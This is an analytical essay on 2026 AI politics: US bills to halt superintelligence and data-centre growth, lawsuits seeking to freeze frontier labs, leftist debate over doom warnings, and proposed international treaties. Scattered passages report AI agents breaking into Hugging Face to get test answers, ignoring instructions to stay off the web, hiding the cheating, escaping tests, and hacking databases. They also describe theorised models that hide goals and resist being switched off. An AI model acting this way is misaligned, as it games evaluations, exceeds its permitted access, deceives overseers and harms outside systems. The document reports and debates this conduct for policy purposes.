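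AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as AGI. The permanent ban could therefore apply to a product already on sale.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call described as including the ability to deceive humans. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had tried to hide their cheating, so a strict regulator could apply this clause to existing models. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. If he wants to leave room for such breakthroughs, the bill should specify how much deception is too much and how the agency would test for it. Otherwise the agency would have to decide which of today's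 models are legal.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but thought "a more measured approach" was necessary.

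### The lawsuit to freeze frontier development

Seven weeks later, on 12 November, the Alliance sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking for something nearly as drastic. Its fellow plaintiffs are Public Citizen and two other nonprofits, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

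Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute that prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the "unlawful" part, a plaintiff can base a claim on a company's breach of another law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI improve itself recursively, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control.

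The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, legally defined as conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's health, safety or property. Besides citing the Hugging Face break-in, they allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

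Private plaintiffs can sue under the statute only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. That precedent should help the nonprofits, but they must show they spent the resources on something other than the lawsuit.

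The nonprofits want the court to stop the five companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best ones they had on the day of the filing. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reported that they also want AI systems barred from independently researching more capable AI. The first order would be harder to write, because a judge would have trouble deciding whether a model that is better at biology and worse at programming is "more capable". It could also affect companies unevenly. If the court limited each company to the level of its own best system, the leader would stay ahead of the other four, and companies outside the suit could overtake all five.

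Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, found the evidence of control problems persuasive but thought the case for this particular order was much harder to make. He pointed out that nobody can predict aircraft or medicines with certainty either, and that society allows them because people can manage the risks. Courts also usually fit an order to the harm the plaintiff has proved. A judge who accepted that agents had broken into databases might require secure test environments and outside monitoring but let development continue.

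The plaintiffs quote the executives' most alarming statements and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." In their reply to the pause letter, by contrast, the AI ethics researchers treated such statements as hype. But even if an executive talks about extinction to impress investors, a plaintiff can cite the remark as evidence that the company knew of the danger. The plaintiffs also quote a warning from Anthropic's share-offering documents that a catastrophe might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

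Public Citizen remains critical of the companies. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, it called a joint industry warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks hypocritical because the companies were fighting to weaken or block safeguards at the same time.

Four of the five defendants sued for failing to stop are also defendants in *Buist*, which alleges that they agreed to slow down. The two suits are compatible, because slowing down under a court order would not be a private agreement.

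California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI under the same statute on 15 November. Unlike the nonprofits, he does not have to show that he lost money. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismissed talk of "rogue" AI as "science fiction fantasies" and called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He blamed the company rather than the software, as Gebru and her colleagues had asked in 2023.

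Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight more states sued the company in October to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. OpenAI's spokesman replied to Florida that safety policies should apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company". The reply is self-serving, but an order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to race. The nonprofits' suit at least covers five companies.

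In mid-November Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in the nonprofits' case and no response from any defendant, and Florida's request was still pending.

### Why the left could support a halt

Many left critics had rejected the 2023 pause and the chief executives' slowdown, partly because the companies would have run them. Under Sanders's bills the government would set the limits, and the data centre bill would let the Energy Department inspect sites and issue subpoenas. This addresses the complaint about self-policing, provided the administration in office will enforce the law.

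The data centre bill also addresses the profit-motive objection, as the 2023 letter did not, because Sanders would keep the halt until Congress had changed how the companies share their wealth. In June he had also proposed giving the public half the ownership of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

People could support the data centre bill without believing in superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* quoted Ocasio-Cortez's reasons, which were immigration agents' use of AI for surveillance, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and rising electricity bills. These are the present harms that AI ethics researchers had said the pause letter neglected.

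The campaign also found allies on the right. On 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Javaid (2026) wrote in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* that the event was meant to persuade Congress to act faster on AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes* that the next day Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who has long campaigned against corporate concentration, backed a pause on advanced AI.

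A coalition like this can agree to stop more easily than on when to start again. A conservative who fears losing control of AI might accept federal safety tests but refuse to make union jobs and wealth sharing conditions for ending the halt. Safety advocates might also object to such conditions, because a data centre moratorium could long outlast the danger if Congress could not agree on electricity prices. They would find the superintelligence bill easier to support, because its pause depends only on the new agency and its safety rules.

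### Whether stopping construction would stop the race

Restricting data centres is a blunt way to limit frontier training. By a rough calculation, a 20-megawatt site could power about 10,000 advanced AI chips, enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs in about a month, so the bill's limit is low enough to cover serious training. But the bill would also stop a company from building a site to answer customers' questions or analyse medical scans, which the same chips can do.

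A construction ban would also leave existing chips free for training. Suppose a company uses 600 megawatts of computing power to serve customers and 400 for research. It could still double its research to 800 megawatts by cutting what it offers customers to 200. It would lose a lot of revenue, so the ban would make racing more expensive but would not prevent it.

Supporters can reply that data centres are easier to inspect than training runs, because a company cannot easily hide a building that uses as much electricity as a town. A regulator could enforce a construction ban immediately, while officials were still learning how to test models. The ban would also give Congress and the companies a strong reason to negotiate, which is why Regunberg called a moratorium the left's only leverage.

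The ban could entrench the companies that already own data centres, which is a more awkward problem for the left. If nobody could build more, the existing ones would become more valuable, as New York's taxi licences did. Google could keep using its own chips or rent them out at a higher price, while a new company could not build any capacity. The bill would require wealth sharing only as a condition for ending the halt, so the owners would keep the extra profits until then. Taxing those profits from the first day would fix this.

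### Construction workers

Building-trades unions have often welcomed data centres because the sites employ many electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers. Their members would be the first to lose work under the moratorium, some of them on half-finished buildings.

Sanders's bill offers construction workers better terms on data centres built after the moratorium. Builders would have to pay prevailing wages, use registered apprenticeships and sign project labour agreements, which set pay and conditions for a whole site before work begins. These guarantees are valuable because many contractors are not unionised. But they would not help an electrician who lost a job this year, and the bill contains no compensation for lost wages. Congress could let companies finish sites already under construction, although that would add a lot of computing power during a halt.

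Other workers have more to fear from AI than from a construction ban. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Unions had also opposed the bipartisan bill in June that would have frozen state AI laws. A union federation could reasonably want both strict AI rules and continued construction, and so support Senator Sanders on safety testing while opposing the moratorium.

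### Foreign developers

The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* called the data centre bill unilateral disarmament. It argued that the United States was already under constant cyberattack, and that the bill would let other countries overtake the American companies best able to find and fix the weaknesses such attacks exploit. A halt with no end date could also easily outlast the American lead, and Amodei considered a slowdown safe only within that lead.

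The export ban is Sanders's main answer. It would keep American companies from moving their chips to a country with weaker rules, a risk Holly Buck raised in objecting to a moratorium, and it would deprive foreign rivals of new American hardware. Those rivals would still have the chips they already owned and any they could make or smuggle in.

The ban might also encourage other governments to pass safety laws in return for chips, but its conditions are too demanding. A country would need laws comparable to everything on Sanders's list, so an ally with excellent safety testing but no rule about electricity bills might not qualify. More countries would probably agree if the bill required only safety laws.

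Foreign developers might also slow down without meaning to. The cheap followers that Goldstein and Salib described are about six months behind and rely partly on copying the leaders. If the leaders stopped, the followers would soon have nothing new to copy and would have to pay for the next advances themselves. They could still overtake the leaders eventually, but it would probably take them longer than the current gap suggests.

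Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would start the pause first and direct the government to seek agreements to ban superintelligence elsewhere.

### What the public wants

In the October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that Ortutay and Sanders reported, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said the pace was "about right" and 8 percent said it was "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

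These answers suggest that the public ranks its priorities more like Sanders than like President Trump. They do not show support for a halt, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want only stricter tests. The size of the majority also varies between polls, and in September only half of the voters in another survey said AI was moving too fast (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

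Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), published on 10 September, provides the most direct evidence of voter support. But Sanders and Casar had announced the bill only a week earlier and did not release its text until 23 September. The voters were therefore judging a pollster's description, and many might answer differently if they knew that the ban could cover models they already used. Support for a pause in principle may well be broad, but the poll is weak evidence of support for this bill's definitions and prison terms.

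Neither bill has become law. The data centre bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in March, and Cappelletti considered the superintelligence bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Both will expire when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Even in the new Democratic Congress, supporters of a halt would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

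## The dispute among socialists over warnings of AI catastrophe

Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence makes little sense unless AI could become roughly as dangerous as its makers say. In September 2026, soon after they announced the ban, socialist writers argued over whether AI could become that dangerous. They were reacting mainly to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there and endorsed Coxon's warning. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Both men feared future systems that improve themselves, and neither thought existing models could kill everyone.

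### Where "criti-hype" came from

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, someone who warns that a social network can control its users' minds confirms what the company would like its advertisers to believe. Emily Bender, one of the four researchers who answered the 2023 pause letter, and the sociologist Alex Hanna applied a similar argument to AI in *The AI Con* (2025). They described AI as elaborate autocomplete and talk of existential risk as a scam.

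Vinsel's word fits outside critics who take a company's boasts at face value. By 2026 people were also using it for warnings from the companies' own staff. The suspicion extends beyond the left. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) made much the same point in the business magazine Fortune.

Anyone who calls a warning criti-hype assumes that it exaggerates and still has to show that it does. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, an essay from the left, objected that "hype" is fundamentally a technical claim about what AI can do, whereas AI is also a set of political projects. Nearly all of the problems would remain if the hype vanished; a surveillance system that works as advertised, for example, is no better than one that doesn't.

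### Seymour's case against the warnings

The British socialist Richard Seymour made the criti-hype argument on 16 September in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He began with the theory behind the warnings, which he traced to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this theory, a model might acquire an unintended goal during training, such as preventing itself from being switched off. It would then have a reason to hide the goal until it could act on it, and to gather money, computing power and control over weapons in the meantime.

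Seymour replied that a language model, like a thermostat, has no goals of its own. Researchers talk about a model's "goals" because this helps them predict its output, but the word only describes a regular pattern. The theory of doom then treats that pattern as a cause that can produce further goals. He thought criti-hype exploited this error.

He accepted that Coxon and Hubinger believed what they said, but argued that the belief also gives people a reason to build the technology, because if conscientious developers don't build it, worse ones will. This reasoning was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 to compete with DeepMind. According to the article's summary, the warnings imply that the companies' work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment, and distract from the damage AI is already doing.

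The thermostat argument is weaker than it looks. A chess program has no wish to win, yet it defends its queen because losing the queen usually leads to losing the game. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July when they broke into Hugging Face for the answers to their test. Whether or not they "wanted" anything, they took a harmful intermediate step that their developer had not asked for. A model's lack of an inner life therefore doesn't show that Seymour is right about extinction, though he may be, since the break-in is still a long way from a lasting plan to take power.

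His point about conscientious developers is better, and it holds even if every warning is sincere. It also supports coordination, because a company can excuse its own racing by pointing to a worse rival only while that rival is free to race, and a binding limit on both removes the excuse.

### Phillips's reply

Leigh Phillips replied to Seymour in Jacobin the next day, but he was answering a post in which Seymour had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit", not the longer article. He granted that scepticism was understandable after expensive enthusiasms such as the metaverse, and after scares about nanotechnology and the Large Hadron Collider that came to nothing. But he cited the story of the boy who cried wolf to argue that false alarms don't rule out a real danger and make people slower to respond to one, so the left should examine the evidence each time.

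Phillips first cited the break-in as evidence. The agents had ignored explicit instructions to stay off the web and had tried to hide what they did, and Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own models had also escaped from tests. He added that many people calling for stronger precautions don't work for AI companies. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had warned of a systemic risk to banks, and Britain's AI Security Institute had turned its attention to cyberattacks and other severe dangers.

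These witnesses support a narrower claim than Hubinger's, since a central banker who worries about hacked banks isn't predicting extinction. Phillips allowed for this, arguing that someone who finds extinction implausible could still conclude that advanced AI is far more dangerous than the sceptics admit. That conclusion is enough to justify strict security rules and outside inspection, but a permanent ban on superintelligence needs a stronger case.

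His remedy was the "pincer movement" of labour power and state regulation. Jacobin presented it as a way to confront the dangers without treating whistleblowers as "tech bros" or manual workers as "class traitors". The second phrase matters because a campaign against data centres can easily turn against the people who build them. Labour power is harder to picture than regulation, because the workers best able to slow an AI company down are its own researchers, and many of them own shares in it. Coxon gave up stock he had not yet received when he left, and few of his colleagues have followed him.

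### Lovely on concentrated power

The journalist Garrison Lovely had proposed a way to resolve this argument before it began. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* reviewed his book *Obsolete* on 8 September 2026. Lovely divides the people in the debate into worriers, who expect advanced AI and fear it, accelerationists, who expect it and want it sooner, and critics such as Bender, who doubt that it is coming. Worriers and critics both want to restrain the industry, but critics agree with accelerationists that hypothetical catastrophes shouldn't decide today's policy.

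Lovely calls himself a reformer. He argues that a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide and a future system that threatens everyone's security both result from "competitive pressure, concentrated power, and a staggering lack of accountability". He also takes the companies' ambitions literally. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Lovely describes this as a machine that produces labour itself. Such a machine would take away most of workers' bargaining power even if it worked perfectly and always stayed under control.

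This is a good reason for people who disagree about extinction risk from AI to campaign together. In an earlier post, *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*, Lovely wrote that the real divide is between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human.

But Lovely's list is open to the Marxists' objection to antimonopoly policy, that breaking up the largest companies would only add competitors. A reformer who wants to reduce both concentrated power and competitive pressure needs rules that bind every developer, however many there are.

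### The World Socialist Web Site on war and ownership

The World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication linked in the United States to the Socialist Equality Party, thought the danger was real but the public alarm about it was a trap. In the site's *Behind the “A.I. Catastrophe” stampede* (2026), Andre Damon argued that the media had turned a genuine warning into an emergency, much as American officials had used the image of a mushroom cloud before invading Iraq. He expected the emergency to tie AI companies more closely to the military and intelligence agencies and put the technology beyond democratic control. He dismissed Amodei's embedded evaluators as self-policing meant to prevent binding regulation.

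That last charge is unfair to Amodei, who asked governments in his essay to make the evaluators compulsory. Damon's forecast was more accurate. Within a month of his article, the government had a task force for the leading AI companies, co-led by the director of national intelligence, but still had no law binding those companies. Amodei had also tied the length of any slowdown to the American lead over China.

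The party's resolution, *AI and the fight for socialism* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026), blames AI's harms on private ownership, the profit system and rival nation-states, and treats hostility to the technology itself as modern Luddism. It reports that a military system incorporating Claude generated about 1,000 bombing targets on the first day of the war on Iran. A slowdown designed to prevent loss of human control wouldn't affect this use, because the model was doing what its users wanted.

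The party therefore wants socialism rather than a slowdown, with AI taken from its present owners and developed for everyone's benefit. It is as critical of Sanders as of Amodei. World Socialist Web Site's *Bernie Sanders’ AI letter* (2026) complained that he was appealing to the good faith of billionaires. It also corrected his example of AI-designed viruses, noting that they infect bacteria and may help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. When Sanders proposed a public stake in the companies, World Socialist Web Site's *Bernie Sanders’ AI “sovereign wealth fund”* (2026) called it a state bailout.

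The letter article pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the model's usual safeguards for the test that led to the break-in, and concluded that the corporation was to blame, not the technology. OpenAI was certainly careless, but a developer can't measure how well a model hacks while safeguards stop it from hacking. A publicly owned laboratory would need to run the same test, and would face the same danger if it contained the model poorly.

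An August essay on the left-wing site ZNetwork raised a similar doubt about whether AI is like a hammer, which is good or bad depending on who uses it, or like biological and nuclear weapons, which are bad whoever owns them. It also suggested that the companies' chief executives may now want power more than profit, each believing that only he can be trusted to win. If so, taking away the profits might not end the race.

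### A profitable warning can be true

The introduction to Naked Capitalism's *Why Artificial Intelligence Must Be Stopped Now* (2024) accused some of the loudest alarmists of wanting to protect the current leader's position in AI, but added that their selfish reasons did not make them wrong. Their warnings still have to be judged on the evidence.

A commercial motive makes a company's warning less informative. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that AI is extremely dangerous. A company would be 90 percent likely to warn of the danger if it were real, and 60 percent likely to warn if it were not, because warnings impress investors. The warning should raise your estimate only to about 14 percent. If the company were equally likely to warn either way, your estimate should stay at 10 percent. It should fall only if companies are *more* likely to warn when there is no danger, which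 nobody in this dispute has shown.

Investors who want AI built as fast as possible also have a financial interest in dismissing the warnings. If a financial motive were enough to discredit a claim, it would discredit their denials as well.

Anthropic's record share offering in November renewed the argument that warnings of AI catastrophe are a sales pitch. In *The Superintelligence Racket*, which *In These Times* published on the day trading began, Alberto Toscano accused the industry of holding the public to ransom. The offering can't show whether the warnings attracted investors, since Anthropic's sales were also growing fast, or whether the warnings are true.

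The claim that the warnings hide present damage is a separate one, and survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little evidence that they have this effect on the public. A week after Phillips's reply, Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) suggested that exaggerating what AI can do causes harm in another way, by encouraging armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready and by making people who don't know the technology more likely to trust its mistakes. This is plausible, but the remedy is to be accurate about where AI is unreliable, because a model that is bad at reading medical scans can still be good at breaking into servers.

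### What evidence would count

The sceptics' case would be stronger if the escapes stopped once companies built better test environments, and if investigators with full access and no financial ties found that harmful behaviour did not carry over from one task to another. It would also be stronger if AI's contribution to AI research levelled off. In *Is AI going to kill us all?*, a Marxist reply to Coxon, Wittekindt (2026) called recursive self-improvement impossible with today's technology. He argued that models get their abilities from humanity's accumulated knowledge, and that bottlenecks strictly limit how fast they can advance.

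"Impossible" is too strong. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and developers now train models heavily on practice problems, which don't run out the way human writing does. Wittekindt's bottlenecks may still slow the process down, which would matter a great deal for policy because a government with ten years to prepare has more options than one with two.

Phillips's side would have a stronger case if models from several companies kept hiding their actions or breaking out of tests despite better barriers and training against such behavior. *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously* made a similar prediction, warning that models trained on the output of older models can pick up their dangerous habits, and that OpenAI was unlikely to go back to an earlier version and retrain because that would be unprofitable. If the same habits appear in cheap copies of the leading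 models, that would support both the safety advocates' fears and the left's explanation of them.

So far the evidence supports Phillips on hacking and leaves the question of extinction open. Both sides have a reason to want government-appointed inspectors whom the companies can't censor. Without them, a sceptic who suspects the companies of exaggerating has to rely largely on what those companies choose to publish.

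### From the danger to the remedy

If the warnings are false, a joint slowdown prevents no disaster and only saves the companies money at their customers' expense. Critics who think the warnings are false tend to reject coordination whoever runs it. When Sanders hosted a panel on existential risk, Bender and Hanna (2026) mocked his "descent into doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, even though he wanted a government to impose the limits. Such critics can still support laws against present harms, as Bender did in 2023.

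A sceptic has to be very confident to reject every slowdown on these grounds. In the example of the two labs, society was better off with the pact once racing imposed an expected harm of more than 4 on the public. If the pact would prevent a catastrophe with a public harm of 400, a 1 percent chance of that catastrophe is enough to reach 4. This argument is weaker if the pact would only delay the catastrophe. Anyone can also justify almost anything by inventing a large enough disaster, so evidence such as the July break-in matters more than Hubinger's 10 percent.

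People who think the danger is real but distrust the companies usually want the state to take over coordination. Phillips and Lovely hold roughly this position. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, summed it up in The Nation as "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively". Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* reached a similar conclusion without settling the argument about extinction. It argued that AI clearly risks other catastrophes and that private companies shouldn't hold so much power over the future. The weakness of this position in 2026 was that President Trump led the government and didn't want a slowdown.

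The World Socialist Web Site argues that ownership must change first, because companies in private hands will turn any slowdown to their own purposes and a capitalist government will help them. Case (2026), in *Billionaire dictatorship or democratic control*, likewise answered the chief executives' proposal by asking who would control the industry. The timing is a problem for anyone who shares Coxon's fear that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, since few socialists expect to have taken over the industry by then. ZNetwork's essay considered pausing first, until there is an acceptable plan for AI or even until society's institutions have changed, though a capitalist government would have to start such a pause.

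## International agreements and objections from the Global South

One government's pause would not bind developers in other countries, so some safety advocates have designed limits that would apply everywhere. Most countries have no company developing frontier AI, so they would be accepting rules that others had largely written. Critics from the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, ask what those countries would give up and what they would get in return.

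### Declarations, inspectors and limits on computing power

The mildest kind of agreement is a summit declaration, which binds no one. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, where companies promised to publish safety frameworks. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the agenda widened from safety to jobs, investment and access, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

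A stronger design copies the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, seal containers and install cameras. An AI agency could keep similar accounts of AI chips and inspect large training runs.

In *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan*, law professors Martin and Kelly expected inspecting AI to be far harder than nuclear inspection. They compared it to controlling biological weapons, where the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a pathogen. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 member states and binding duties, but enforcement is weak. Negotiators spent a decade on an inspection system for it, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Martin and Kelly still thought the convention had probably reduced the danger. For an AI treaty, they suggested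 either starting with a general convention and adding binding limits later, as governments did for climate change, or starting with only the countries that lead in AI.

A treaty could also limit the computing power that developers use for training. Such limits are easier to check than limits on what a model can do, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few factories can make.

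The narrowest design is a bargain between the United States and China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company is so far ahead that China threatens war. The two governments then agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly, and China may also receive the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains. A deal like this could prevent a war without giving any other country a vote or a share of the gains.

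### A draft treaty in detail

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combined most of these designs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It sorts training runs by size:

| Calculation used in training | Who may do it |
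|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOPs | Anyone, without permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOPs | Developers with written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOPs | Nobody, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |

The upper limit is about a quarter of the computation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. People could keep using models trained before the treaty, but nobody could add more than 10²³ FLOPs of training to them.

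The lower limit would affect much smaller developers. The treaty lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOPs in about two weeks. At a rental price of $3 an hour per chip, that run would cost about $17,000. A university in Nairobi could therefore need permission from two foreign governments for a $17,000 experiment.

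Inspectors would read the training code and data to check that the developer used only approved methods. An international technical body would monitor larger groups of chips with cameras, power measurements and staff on site. If someone suspected a secret project, inspectors could demand access within 24 hours.

The United States and China would make the important decisions as the only initial members of an Executive Council. The council would appoint the head of the technical body and could act only unanimously, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could invite other countries to join its debates, but it could amend the treaty without their consent. Surprise inspections would also need its unanimous approval, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory, while a country outside the council, such as Brazil, could not.

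Members would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

Scher and colleagues were this strict because they estimated that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. If a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, a treaty cannot allow any exceptions. Someone who thinks that outcome unlikely will find the terms far too strict.

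### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Contacts between the American and Chinese governments are still far from this. When officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* called this a mismatch. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The first round took place that September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

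Later that month, at a summit in Washington, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

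The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the talks would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported a week later that neither side had said publicly who would staff the planned AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged the two governments to consider limiting the pace of AI development, which would be a much larger step.

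The channel could still be useful. If agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese bank, an early warning might stop Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. The same agents could also attack a bank in Lagos, but Nigeria has no such channel.

### Rules written by others

Much of the criticism of such arrangements draws on decolonial theory, which studies how colonial patterns of power persist after independence. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) brought this theory to AI research. Shakir Mohamed, who is South African, and William Isaac worked at DeepMind, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry. The paper described poorer countries as a source of cheap labour for AI and a place to test unfinished systems, and noted that richer countries dominated discussions of AI governance.

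They proposed that researchers examine whose interests their technical choices serve, that people at the centre of the field learn from those at its edges, which they called "reverse tutelage", and that the communities AI affects build political ties with one another. The MIRI draft does roughly the opposite of the second proposal, because the two most powerful countries decide and the rest may offer advice. Png warned in a later paper, *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), that inviting southern participants can leave the balance of power unchanged, and the draft's invitation to debate without a vote seems a fair example.

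Scher and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that only the United States and China are indispensable and that a small council can react faster. They also allowed for more members, particularly states with "specific leverage over AI development". That is realistic, but it means a country would earn a seat by being able to cause trouble, and the countries most exposed to a disaster often have the least leverage.

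Another objection is that a treaty could permanently bar some countries from a technology that others are allowed to have. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), written after India's nuclear tests. He asked why nuclear deterrence should be acceptable for the West but not for India. Singh was a conservative nationalist defending his government's weapons, so the objection is not unique to the left.

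This objection applies only partly to the MIRI draft, which would ban everyone from building superintelligence. The United States and China would give up the most, because they are closest to building it. But American and Chinese companies could keep selling the large models they had already trained, while a Kenyan or Indonesian company could not train a competing model. The treaty would also make it hard to buy the machines that manufacture AI chips, so a country without a chip industry would probably stay without one.

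### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is the usual precedent for an AI treaty. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other member promised never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect its nuclear material.

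In return, the treaty promised that they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that already had it, and that the five nuclear powers would negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament. The treaty did not set a date for disarmament or a penalty for failing to disarm.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did benefit the non-nuclear states, because it helped keep their neighbours from getting the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American alliances also reassured countries such as Germany and Japan.

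Poorer countries have received only some of the peaceful nuclear technology they were promised. The IAEA has helped them treat cancer and breed better crops, but Africa still has only one working nuclear power station, in South Africa. The cost of reactors probably explains the lack of power stations more than the treaty does.

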